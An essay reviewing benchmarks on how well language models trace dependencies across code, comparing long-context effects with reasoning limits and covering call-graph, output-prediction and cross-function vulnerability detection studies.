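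The tables show little of the "brittle behavior" that the abstract also reports when the input contains irrelevant cues. Maharaj and colleagues tested this by keeping the relevant snippet in place and inserting an irrelevant one at the start, middle or end. On the Java questions at 128,000 tokens with options, Llama 3.1 405B scored 76.3% without the extra snippet and between 76.3% and 78.1% with it. Without options, its score rose from 47.4% to between 49.1% and 54.4%, while Granite's fell from 51.8% to between 39.5% and 47.4%.

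The weak effect is hardly surprising. Unlike a test file with its own `LIMIT = 500`, the added snippet did not resemble the correct answer, and the input already contained over 100,000 tokens of other code. Assogba and Ren's look-alikes are better distractors because they have the same form as the relevant functions, and five of them hurt performance far more in a much shorter prompt.

### Answering without written steps

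In both short-prompt experiments, the models had to answer immediately. Assogba and Ren forced the open models to begin their answer with a quotation mark, and added an opening quotation mark to the prompt for the GPT models. They were interested in code completion, which leaves no time for reasoning. Štorek and colleagues told the models to output nothing extra and supplied the beginning of the answer, up to where the value goes.

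This restriction probably accounts for much of the loss. A model that could write before answering might copy the target function next to its answer and then work through the lines, as in the recitation method that Du and colleagues tried on maths problems. Qwen 2.5 Coder copied functions with at least 95% accuracy and solved 85% of SemTrace problems without filler. If combining the two steps caused no further loss, it would solve about 81% at any position, compared with 5% at its worst. Štorek and colleagues did not test this. A chain of calls would be harder, since the model would have to find and copy each function. But the assistants programmers use can normally write out such steps.

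Qwen3-30B-thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers, was the only model in the table above whose accuracy hardly depended on position. The reasoning may explain this, but the model also differs from Granite and Llama in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Long context also lowers accuracy when models write out their reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) put long stretches of Shakespeare in front of olympiad-level maths problems. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its reasoning shrank from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, and it also wrote much less. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs made almost no difference to either model. The models needed no information from the added text to solve the problems. They seem to have lost accuracy partly because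 they stopped reasoning sooner. If the same happens with code, a model might follow two calls in a chain and stop before the third.

No published study repeats Assogba and Ren's test or SemTrace on models released in 2026, and the newest models that Maharaj and colleagues used date from 2025. A repeat could well give different results, because position effects vary widely between models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested an initial set of five models with 64,000 tokens of ordinary prose as filler. Qwen 2.5-7B, from the same family as the Qwen coder in SemTrace, lost about 30 points in the middle of the input, while three of the other four models stayed within 4 points.

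## Experiments that take length away: short programs and hand-picked files

Burying a function in unrelated code adds distance and distraction to the function's own difficulty. Another way to test the common claim is to remove the unrelated code. If a model still misses a dependency when everything it needs fits in a few hundred tokens, the likely cause is weak reasoning, unless the model misread the question or the scoring is wrong.

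A model's score on short programs also serves as a baseline. If the model scores lower on long programs, only the difference can be due to length.

### Inside one function

*CORE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines in C/C++, Java and Python. It uses only functions that call nothing else in the program except libraries, so every dependency is within one function. The questions cover data dependencies (one value feeds into another), control dependencies (a condition decides whether a line runs) and information flow (which combines the two). Models had to decide whether one variable or line depends on another and give the chain of links between them. In a separate task, they had to list everything that a given variable or line depends on.

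| Model | Is there a dependency? (F1) | Correct chain (%) | Complete list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o3 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 84.0 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.2 | 58.4 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 43.6 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 28.5 | 3.3 |

Llama did little better than a model that always answered yes, which would get an F1 of about 64 on these questions. The top three are reasoning models, which write out steps before answering, and they recognised most dependencies.

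The scores in the last column make the models look worse than they are, because one missing item makes the whole list wrong. In the data-dependency questions, a variable has 7.7 sources on average. A model that found each source 90% of the time would give a complete list only about 44% of the time, which is close to o3's 42% on those questions.

Xie and colleagues also found that models gave 8.9–15.8% fewer correct chains in the longest functions than in the shortest. The number of conditions mattered more, with a gap of 24.4–44.6% between functions with few and many. Longer functions tend to have more conditions, so the two effects overlap, but even 100 lines is a very short text for these models.

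The largest drop came when the source was below the line that depended on it, which happens in loops. If a loop first adds `bonus` to `total` and then sets a new `bonus`, the second line affects the first on the next pass. In such cases Claude 3.7's F1 fell by up to 49.5%, although the two lines could be next to each other. Distraction had a comparatively small effect. Removing everything in the file except the function improved results by at most 5.7%.

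### Call graphs of short programs

TraceEval, the benchmark from Li and colleagues that includes the Java `close` example, tests links between functions rather than within them. Its test set has 2,129 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java. GPT-5.4 made them from files in public repositories by replacing imports with stand-ins and adding code that calls the functions. The instructions asked for 15 to 40 lines and allowed simplification, so the programs are somewhat simpler than the original files.

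Li and colleagues then ran each program and recorded which functions called which others, about three calls per program. The recorded calls are the correct answers. The prompt names each function that makes calls, asks which functions it calls when the program runs, and tells the model not to explain. These are some of the results, averaged over the three languages:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
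|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8 | 81.9 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 78.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 41.9 | 52.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.5 | 23.1 | 31.8 |

Opus found 82% of the calls that took place, but about a third of the calls it named did not take place. The programs were only around 50 lines long, so distance can't explain much of these errors.

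Li and colleagues examined a sample of the calls that Opus wrongly named and found three main kinds of mistake. This small program could produce all of them:

```python
class Store:
    def cap(self, n):
        return min(n, 50)

class BulkStore(Store):
    def cap(self, n):
        return min(n, 500)

def refund(n):
    return -n

def place(n, store: Store):
    if n < 0:
        return refund(n)
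    return 2 * store.cap(n)

bulk = BulkStore()
place(45, bulk)
```

Leaving aside the built-in `min`, two calls take place when it runs. The main program calls `place`, and `place` calls `BulkStore.cap`.

A model might wrongly answer that `place` calls `refund`. The call is in the code, but it runs only for negative numbers, and `n` is 45. Opus made this mistake on a JavaScript function that calls `inherit` unless it receives a string and a list, which is what the program passed it.

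A model might also answer that `place` calls `Store.cap`, because the function's first line declares `store` to be a `Store`. But the object passed in is a `BulkStore`, so Python runs `BulkStore`'s `cap` instead. Opus made the same mistake with `Directory` and `ZipRODirectory`.

Finally, a model might list `BulkStore` itself as something the main program calls. The program does create a `BulkStore` object, but `BulkStore` is a class with no setup method of its own for Python to run. In a Java program that created a `DetailFragment` and then called several of its methods, Opus named the methods correctly but also listed the class name by itself.

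### What the TraceEval score leaves out

The class name mistake is a matter of format, and Li and colleagues say a stricter answer format would remove it without any change in the model's ability. The mistake about the branch that did not run is harder to classify. *Dissecting Software Graphs* (2026), a study of software testing, distinguishes static call graphs, which cover the calls that could happen, from dynamic ones, which contain only calls that did happen in some run. The call from `place` to `refund` belongs in a static graph, and someone looking for security flaws would want it there. But the prompt asked what happens when the program runs, and the input was in the code, so Opus was wrong to include the call. It found a real link but failed to work out that the condition was false.

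The effect on the score can be large. Suppose a reader of the program above finds both calls that ran but also lists `refund` and the class name. Recall is 100%, but precision is 50%, so F1 is 67, only six points below Opus's average.

Still, the scoring can't explain the whole shortfall, because Opus's recall of 81.9% would limit its F1 to 90 even if no wrongly named call counted against it. Some of the missing calls may also be naming errors, since confusing `Store.cap` with `BulkStore.cap` both adds a wrong call and misses a right one. Li and colleagues examined only wrongly named calls and don't give the share of each kind of mistake, so we can't tell how far the score understates what Opus understood. Gemini's result looks especially suspect because its recall in Java was 8.5%, far below the 35.1% of a small open model. That gap seems more likely to reflect how Gemini wrote its answers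 than how well it read the code.

Newer models can also resolve some dynamic dispatch. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026), which tests models on compiled programs, describes a C++ call for which the machine code gives only a position in a table of function addresses. Eleven classes had their own function at that position, and GPT-5.6 Sol named all eleven. This is one case, chosen to illustrate a success, and the task was to identify which functions could run, whereas the task in TraceEval is to identify which one did.

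### Fine-tuning on call graphs

Li and colleagues also used LoRA to train three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 8,454 similar programs from other repositories. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct call graph for each program and had it explain how the graph follows from the code. The Qwen models learned to write such an explanation before giving the answer.

| Model size | F1 before | F1 after | Precision after | Recall after |
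|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 9.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 62.7 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 68.4 | 75.5 | 62.5 |
| 32 billion | 46.6 | 71.2 | 80.7 | 63.6 |

The largest model finished within two points of Opus. A larger share of the calls it named were correct, but it missed 36% of the calls that ran, twice the share Opus missed. Its precision had nearly doubled, while its recall had risen by only 11 points. Recall was almost the same for all three sizes, even though the largest model has over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

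This suggests that the training mainly taught the models which calls to count and how to write them down. Li and colleagues similarly describe the gains at small sizes as mostly bookkeeping. The comparison with Opus also favours the trained models, which could reason in writing before they answered.

Skill at this task may not help with others. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* trained models on call graphs and maps of data flow and found that they got no better at writing, summarising or translating code.

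### The right files and nothing else

Real programs rarely fit in 50 lines, but experimenters can still remove the search problem by giving a model only the relevant files, known as an oracle context. *RepoReasoner* uses this method with tests from 14 Python repositories, mostly scientific software. The researchers ran each test and recorded the files whose functions it used. They then hid the expected value in one of the test's checks and asked the model to supply it.

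One test creates a climate model's surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and checks the shape of the resulting temperature array. The answer is `(90, 180, 1)`. The final 1 can't be worked out from the test alone, so the language model has to follow the values through several functions and classes in other files.

There are 858 such questions. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers with up to 10,000 tokens of oracle files, and with 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of files that a search program chose for sharing words with the test:

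| Model | Oracle | Oracle, new inputs | 10,000 retrieved | 30,000 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.4 | 58.4 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9 | 45.9 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8 | 42.0 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 34.1 | 36.7 |

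Models scored between 8.5 and 14.8 points higher when given the right files than when given 10,000 retrieved tokens. Even with the right files, the best model got 31% of the answers wrong. For every model here, the error rate with the right files was at least twice the number of points lost by using retrieval instead.

Tripling the retrieved text from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens changed scores by between −2.6 and +4.3 points. The longer input contains more of the needed files but also more irrelevant ones, so a small overall change could hide two larger effects that mostly cancel out. These results don't support the idea that the added length is harmful in itself.

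The oracle context is an imperfect control. Whole files contain functions that the test never uses, so some distraction remains. A limit of 10,000 tokens could cut off needed code when the files are long. A record of function calls could also leave out a file such as `config.py`, and a model that never saw `LIMIT` would fail even if its reasoning were sound.

The second column is a check for memorised answers, since the repositories are public. An AI tool changed the inputs of each test and updated the expected value, but did not change the code under test. Every model did worse, by 3.0 to 8.8 points, and *RepoReasoner* attributes this to memorisation. But the tool was told to design more complex tests and consider edge cases, so the new questions may be harder. With 10,000 retrieved tokens, the same change lowered scores by at most 2.5 points. If the models were recalling answers, scores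 should have fallen at least as much there, because the models had less of the code to work from.

The researchers sorted 200 wrong answers by hand to see why models failed. Depending on the model, 50.0–82.9% were wrong values in the correct format. In one case, the model answered with a variable that the test defines only after the check. Other answers were wrong only in form, such as `abc` without its quotation marks, or gave a name or an internal part of the result where the test expected the full value. Formatting caused 35.3% of Qwen-2.5-14B's errors but only 5.2% of the errors made by the version trained on code. So the scores somewhat understate what the models worked out, though at least half of every model's errors were wrong values.

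### Naming the files that run

In *RepoReasoner*'s other task, which has 169 questions, a model picks from a pool the files that a test causes to run. In the oracle version, every file in the pool is a correct answer, so the model could get full marks by copying the whole list.

DeepSeek-R1 named 35.7% of the correct files, GPT-4.1-Mini 35.5% and Qwen3-235B 38.7%. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash named more than half, with 55.8%. The first three rarely named a wrong file, with precision between 91% and 95%.

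*RepoReasoner* concludes that models recognise files the test imports directly but fail to trace the links beyond them. If so, this would be strong evidence for the reasoning explanation, since the pool contains no distracting files. But a model could also get these scores by interpreting the question differently. When a test runs, Python may execute base classes, helper functions and input checks in a dozen files. The recording includes all of those files, but a programmer asked which files a test invokes might name only the three or four main ones. The task also asks the model to pick the relevant files from a pool, which suggests that some are irrelevant, even though every file in the oracle version is relevant.

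The output questions give some reason to favour this second reading. DeepSeek-R1 got 69.1% of the values right with oracle files, and many of those values depend on code several files away. It would be surprising if a model that could do this could not trace two thirds of the files involved. But the questions differ and some values can be guessed, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The pool may also have been too small to hold every file in the longest chains, which would lower recall for all models. Asking a yes-or-no question about each file would show whether the models failed to trace the links or left files out for other reasons.

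### Newer models, with and without written reasoning

All of *RepoReasoner*'s models date from 2025 or earlier, and TraceEval told models not to explain their answers. More recent work on single programs shows how much both facts matter. The easiest tracing problems no longer challenge the leading models. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 made very few mistakes on questions asking students to trace short code.

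*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), from October, is much harder. It consists of 400 cases from 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, and models have to predict what each program does without running it. One program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counters after each character. With a string of 5 characters, it prints 9. With 1,002 characters, it prints 251,502. Each case asks for the output of a short run, the output of a long run, and the values of certain variables partway through the long run's main loop and just after it. These are the percentages correct, with the models' reasoning set to high or turned off:

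| Model | Short run | Long run | During the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

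For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest available setting, which may still allow a little reasoning. Reasoning doubled its score on short runs and raised DeepSeek's nearly fivefold, with the same program and input. So a model that has to answer at once can lose half or more of its accuracy even without a long context. This makes it more likely that banning written steps lowered scores in experiments such as SemTrace, and not only burying the code.

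Long runs remain hard even with reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 16 points between short and long runs of the same code. Across all the models, 528 Python answers went from right to wrong when the input was changed to produce the longer run, and 147 went from wrong to right. The program text was identical and the longer string in the example adds only about a thousand characters, so the difficulty comes more from the number of steps and the size of the values than from the distance between lines. The two runs can also take different branches, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of steps. A statistical analysis that adjusted for the model and the type of question found only a weak link between errors and run length.

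A short program that runs for many steps could still create the problem of long input, because a model that writes out a thousand updates has to find the latest value among a thousand similar ones in its own notes. The benchmark didn't record how the models reasoned, so this is only a possibility.

Scores on variable values are lower partly because the questions are stricter. In the example, the model must give three values after the loop, only one of which is the number the program prints, 251,502. The model can sometimes get the printed number by recognising a familiar algorithm and using a formula, but this may not help with the other two.

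One set of cases uses a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other setting answered any correctly. A single routine is weak evidence about library code in general, but this is real code of a kind that programmers use.

### Right answers from wrong steps

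A correct output doesn't prove that a model followed the program. In *CoRE*, a benchmark unrelated to CORE, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for both the final output and intermediate values. They used 60 programming problems, each with several solutions that do the same thing in different ways. Answering directly, GPT-5 predicted every output of every solution correctly for 84.6% of the problems, but it got only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values right. When it reasoned step by step, its score on the intermediate questions rose to 64.9%.

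Gao, Peng and colleagues call this superficial execution. Their results suggest that GPT-5 often reached the output by a shortcut, such as recognising what the code was for. The later figure is harder to interpret because, with step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on intermediate questions, although their strict output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. The intermediate scores may be so close because about a third of the questions, which language models wrote and people checked, are ambiguous or have wrong answers.

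Models also did best on code written by models from the same family. Two solutions with the same behaviour and similar length can therefore differ in difficulty for a model because one is written in a more familiar style.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested more directly whether models rely on familiarity. They gave open models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked whether a program would run or break one of the rules. Half of the human-written programs in the set are 19 lines or shorter. In one version, they swapped the meanings of common symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction. The models did especially badly on that version because they tended to follow the symbols' usual meanings instead of those given in the prompt.

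### Keeping track of changes

Programs often change stored data and use it again later, so a mistake about one call can lead to a mistake about the next. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests a single step. It gave seven models the current state, an action and the code for that action, and asked them to predict the returned message and the new state. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 predicted the message correctly in 75.7% of the cases where the state changed, but the new state in only 22.7%. None of the seven models got more than 23.0% of the new states right.

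*CTE-Bench* (2026) tests models on a series of calls to a service that remembers earlier calls. The models had to predict how a change to the service would alter its later responses. Four current models scored between 54.3% and 61.7% when they could see the correct earlier responses, and between 23.2% and 33.2% when they couldn't. When they had to build on their own predictions, they usually made their first mistake within three calls. Three calls is hardly a long context, and the models got many predictions wrong even when they had no earlier mistakes to build on.

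Models also seem to be worse at finding faults in code than at confirming that it is correct. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), models judged whether programs have certain properties, such as always terminating. In programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models became much worse at spotting violations but remained accurate when the property holds. A model that assumes code is correct unless it notices a fault would produce the same pattern.

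## Finding security flaws that cross function boundaries

Looking for security flaws puts the common claim to a practical test. Many flaws come to light only when a reader follows a value from where it enters a program (the source) to where the program uses it unsafely (the sink), and the path often runs through several functions. In the program below, which charges 2 for each item, every function looks reasonable on its own:

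```python
def read_quantity(form):
    return int(form["quantity"])

def order(form):
    n = read_quantity(form)
    return charge(n)

def charge(n):
    # n is never negative
    return 2 * n
```

`charge` relies on a check that no function makes. If a customer types −45, `charge` returns −90, and the shop owes the customer money. A test for negative numbers in any of the three functions would fix this. But a reader who sees only `charge` can't tell whether the program has a flaw, because `read_quantity` might reject negative numbers.

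*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. One function can report success while setting a pointer to null, meaning it points to nothing. Its caller, in another file, checks for errors but not for a null pointer. The first function might be fine with a caller that checked for null, so the flaw lies in the combination of the two.

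Flaws that cross function boundaries seem to be common. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions and a summary of each known flaw, and asked whether the function alone was enough to judge the flaw. The model answered no for 99 of them (71.7%). The missing evidence was in a called function in 60% of these cases, in a caller's checks in 19%, and in a type definition or a global constant such as `LIMIT` in 13%. The exact shares depend on one model's judgement.

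### Appending the callers and callees

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same group, tested the obvious remedy of showing a model the surrounding functions as well. It used three collections of C and C++ functions: PrimeVul (5,508 functions), TitanVul (13,038) and CleanVul (4,348). Half of the functions in each are vulnerable, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

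They trained two small code classifiers, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, first on the functions alone and then with the code of callers, callees and global variables appended. In a later version, they appended short notes about the most relevant of these instead. These are the percentages of functions that the classifiers labelled correctly:

| Collection | Classifier | Function alone | With raw context | With selected notes |
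|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 53.2 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| PrimeVul | UniXcoder | 56.7 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| TitanVul | CodeBERT | 54.4 | 53.9 | 52.9 |
| TitanVul | UniXcoder | 63.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| CleanVul | CodeBERT | 55.7 | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| CleanVul | UniXcoder | 58.2 | 55.2 | 54.8 |

Accuracy fell every time, but by at most 3.5 points. On PrimeVul, CodeBERT caught more of the vulnerable functions with raw context, 73% instead of 63%, but only because it flagged more functions, vulnerable or not.

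Li and colleagues blame noise in the added code, which is the distraction explanation. Distance is unlikely to be the cause, because the whole input was at most 1,024 tokens. Capacity may have played a part too. The target function could fill most of that limit, and the functions they analysed had about eight callees each on average, so much of the useful context probably didn't fit. And a classifier that scores 53% on the function alone has learned so little about flaws that it is unlikely to use extra evidence well.

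### Profiling, selecting and reasoning

Their own method, CPRVul, starts by building a code property graph, a map that combines a program's syntax, its order of execution and the flow of its data. From this it extracts the target function's callers, callees and global variables. It then has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each item. A caller's profile records where its data comes from and whether it has checked that data. For `read_quantity`, a callee of `order`, the profile might say that it returns customer input unchecked.
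2. GPT-4.1 scores each profile for its relevance to the target function, and the method keeps the highest-scoring items that fit.
3. For each training example, GPT-4.1 explains why the function is vulnerable or safe, with the actual fix and a description of the flaw to help it. Qwen2.5-Coder models learn to produce such explanations. When tested, they see only the function and the selected context.

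To measure what the steps contribute, Li and colleagues removed the first two together and then the third. The first three rows show accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Version | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| Without profiling and selection | 65.4 | 72.2 | 62.5 |
| Without reasoning | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained, function alone | 51.9 | 51.4 | 51.8 |

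Profiling and selection added about 2 points, while reasoning added 12 to 21. These results favour the reasoning explanation. If distraction were the main problem, cleaning up the context should have helped more, and it should also have helped CodeBERT and UniXcoder.

The size of the reasoning gain is less certain. The large Qwen model trained on labels alone did worse than the much smaller UniXcoder did without context, so that training may have gone badly. The comparison also lacks a model trained to reason about the function without its context, which would show how much the context contributes.

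CPRVul did especially well on access-control flaws, where the relevant checks are often spread over several functions. On PrimeVul, its accuracy on these flaws was 79%, compared with 52% for UniXcoder. On TitanVul, it did worse than UniXcoder at finding double frees, where a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Finding one requires noticing that two names refer to the same memory and working out the order of events. Both comparisons used fewer than 50 functions.

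### The same experiment with larger models

CodeBERT (2020) and UniXcoder (2022) only output a label. A large model can write out a comparison of two functions before giving a label, so it might make better use of the same context.

Lira and colleagues tested this with four newer models on vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python, asking each model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. On functions tested both with and without the extra code, adding the callees cut GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy from 73.8% to 54.0%, and adding the callers cut GPT-5 Mini's from 87.8% to 77.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 95%, with no statistically significant change. The C prompts averaged under 5,000 tokens even with the added code, so long distances again don't explain the drops.

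But every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. *Graph Is the Verifier* used a stricter measure, which counts a pair as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version of a function and clears the fixed one. Given only the function, GPT-5.5 flagged 93.8% of the vulnerable versions but got only 15.2% of the pairs right. The drop in GPT-4.1 Mini's score could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to flag fewer functions, whether or not they are vulnerable.

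The test set also included any vulnerable function for which the researchers could find a caller or callee, whether or not the flaw depended on it. Given only the function, Claude Haiku 4.5 fully and correctly explained 93.6% of the flaws in a sample. Either most of these flaws were visible inside one function, or the model had memorized them from public reports. The experiment therefore shows that extra code can make weaker models less reliable, but it provides little evidence about flaws that cross functions.

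In *Graph Is the Verifier*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained to look up callers, callees and data flow in a code property graph, and rewarded for citing the right evidence. It got 37.8% of the pairs right, using about four queries per function. Claude Opus 4.7 got 27.3% without this training, but it was given only the function. JitVul, an agent that could also look up callers and callees, got 5.1%, so access to the right functions is evidently not enough if a model can't identify what matters in them.

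### Describing each function once

Program analysis has a way to follow values between functions without keeping all the code in view. Summary-based analysis describes each function once by its effect on inputs and outputs, then combines the descriptions along the call graph, usually starting with functions that call nothing else. For the three-file example, the summaries would be:

| Function | Summary |
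|---|---|
| `cap(n)` | returns the smaller of `n` and `LIMIT`, which is 50, and changes nothing else |
| `place(n)` | returns twice the smaller of `n + 10` and 50 |

Writing the second summary requires only the code of `place` and the first summary. The answer for `place(45)` is then 100, twice the smaller of 55 and 50. In the shop program, `read_quantity` returns any whole number the customer types, while `charge` requires a number that isn't negative. The mismatch is easy to see when the two summaries are side by side, even if the functions are 400,000 tokens apart. The method therefore deals with distance and much of the distraction, and divides the reasoning into small steps.

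The information lost depends on what the summaries leave out. The summary of `cap` has to include `LIMIT`, even though `LIMIT` is neither an argument nor a returned value. Aliasing can also make the summary wrong. If another function lowers the limit through a second name, the summary still lists it as 50.

Recursion causes a different problem, since summarizing a function that calls itself requires that function's own summary, which doesn't exist yet. An analysis can start with a provisional summary and revise it until it stops changing, or it can stop at a fixed depth, which may miss something.

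Some functions also behave differently for different callers, such as the version of `place` that accepts either a `Store` or a `BulkStore`. One summary for both cases will be vague, but with a separate summary for each case, the number of summaries can grow quickly in a large program. A summary written for one purpose may also not suit another. "Limits an order to 50" is a fair description of `cap`, but it omits that `cap` lets negative numbers through.

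### Language models as function readers

*Boosting Pointer Analysis With LLM-Enhanced Allocation Function Detection* (2025) distinguishes between using language models to improve an existing static analysis tool and using them to look for flaws directly. IRIS takes the first approach, using a model to label a project's sources and sinks so that CodeQL can trace the paths between them. RepoAudit takes the second approach, with a method close to summary-based analysis.

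*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for null pointers, memory leaks and uses of memory after the program has released it. A simple pattern matcher finds the starting points, such as lines that set a pointer to null. A language model then reads one function and lists where the value can go along each possible path. RepoAudit stores the result and, if the value leaves the function, uses the call graph to move on to the caller or callee, following a value through at most four functions. Unlike a full summary-based analysis, it describes only the functions that a suspicious value reaches. Finally, it checks whether the conditions along the whole path contradict each other.

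RepoAudit, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported 40 real bugs and 11 false ones in 15 projects averaging 251,000 lines, a precision of 78.4%. Of the 40 real bugs, 21 crossed function boundaries. RepoAudit found all 21 bugs that earlier work had reported, which is the only available measure of its recall. The average cost was $2.54 per project. At ten tokens a line, an average project would come to 2.5 million tokens, so context capacity is a real limit here. Some estimates exaggerate this limit. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) says that a repository of 8,000 methods would take hundreds of millions of tokens, which would be at least 12,500 tokens per method.

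In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the capacity problem by giving a model just the functions involved in the bugs that RepoAudit had found. They prompted it to find the bugs directly, with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model found one bug when it was given single functions and ten when it was given several together. The comparison favours RepoAudit, since it uses only bugs that RepoAudit had already found. But the model still missed most of the bugs when the relevant code was in its prompt, which suggests that reasoning was the main difficulty, at least for models of that generation.

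### An independent test on whole projects

RepoAudit did far worse in other hands. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested it and several other systems on 265 known flaws, 110 in C and C++ projects and 155 in Java. Codex and Claude Code, general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, had no special method for finding flaws. These are the percentages over all the types of flaw that each system covers:

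| System | C/C++ recall | C/C++ precision | Java recall | Java precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60.0 | 40.5 | 63.9 | 51.6 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1 | 26.6 | 81.9 | 33.2 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | not covered | not covered |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | not covered | not covered | 31.4 | 7.4 |
| CodeQL | 13.6 | 1.3 | 14.2 | 10.0 |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a warning that doesn't match a known flaw counts as false even though it might point to a new one. The gap in recall is too large to dismiss.

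Most misses occurred because the agents did not recognise or examine functions with a special role in a particular project. In one case, neither agent identified `nlmsg_new` as a function that reserves memory, so neither detected that another function failed to release it. The file was over 17,000 lines long. Li and colleagues then specified which functions reserve and release memory in each project, in effect giving the systems a one-line summary of each. Recall on the 50 memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code, from 6% to 56% for CodeQL and from zero to 48% for RepoAudit. The agents could already do most of the reasoning but lacked information about the functions being called.

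The flaws that the agents missed tended to be in larger files, which gives some support to the common claim about long contexts. But the agents searched these files by keyword and did not necessarily read them in full, so they may have missed flaws because a search failed rather than because attention decayed. Other misses had nothing to do with length. In the image program ImageMagick, Claude Code overlooked a memory leak in a function that reserves memory and returns early, 15 lines later, without releasing it. Claude Code relied on a release further down that the early return skips.

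The researchers also ran the systems on 24 current projects and modules, ranging from about 1,700 to 6 million lines. Codex gave 44 warnings, 9 of them false, while Claude Code gave 131, 103 of them false. Codex did the labelling, which could favour its own warnings, but people checked a sample of 621 labels and agreed with 94%.

### Locating flaws without a hint

In a harder test, an agent receives only the general type of flaw and must identify the files that contain it. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) sets 500 such tasks in 290 repositories and limits the agent to 15 commands for searching and reading. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average F1 of only 22.9, and for 38.4% of the tasks no model named any correct file. Given the repaired version of the code, GPT-5.5 still reported a flaw 72% of the time.

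The scores partly reflect the test's rules. Only files changed by the official repair count as correct, though a large repository may contain other flaws of the same type, and the limit of fifteen commands is tight. CyberGym removes much of the search by giving agents descriptions of known flaws to reproduce. Claude Code with the model GLM-5.3 succeeds on 84.5% of its tasks, according to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026).

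Priyanshu and colleagues also found that agents did better when most of a repository's code was in a few files, while the number of files the agents had to find made almost no difference. This suggests that searching a scattered codebase was harder than dealing with a flaw that touched several files, but all the repository features they examined together explained less than a fifth of the variation in scores.

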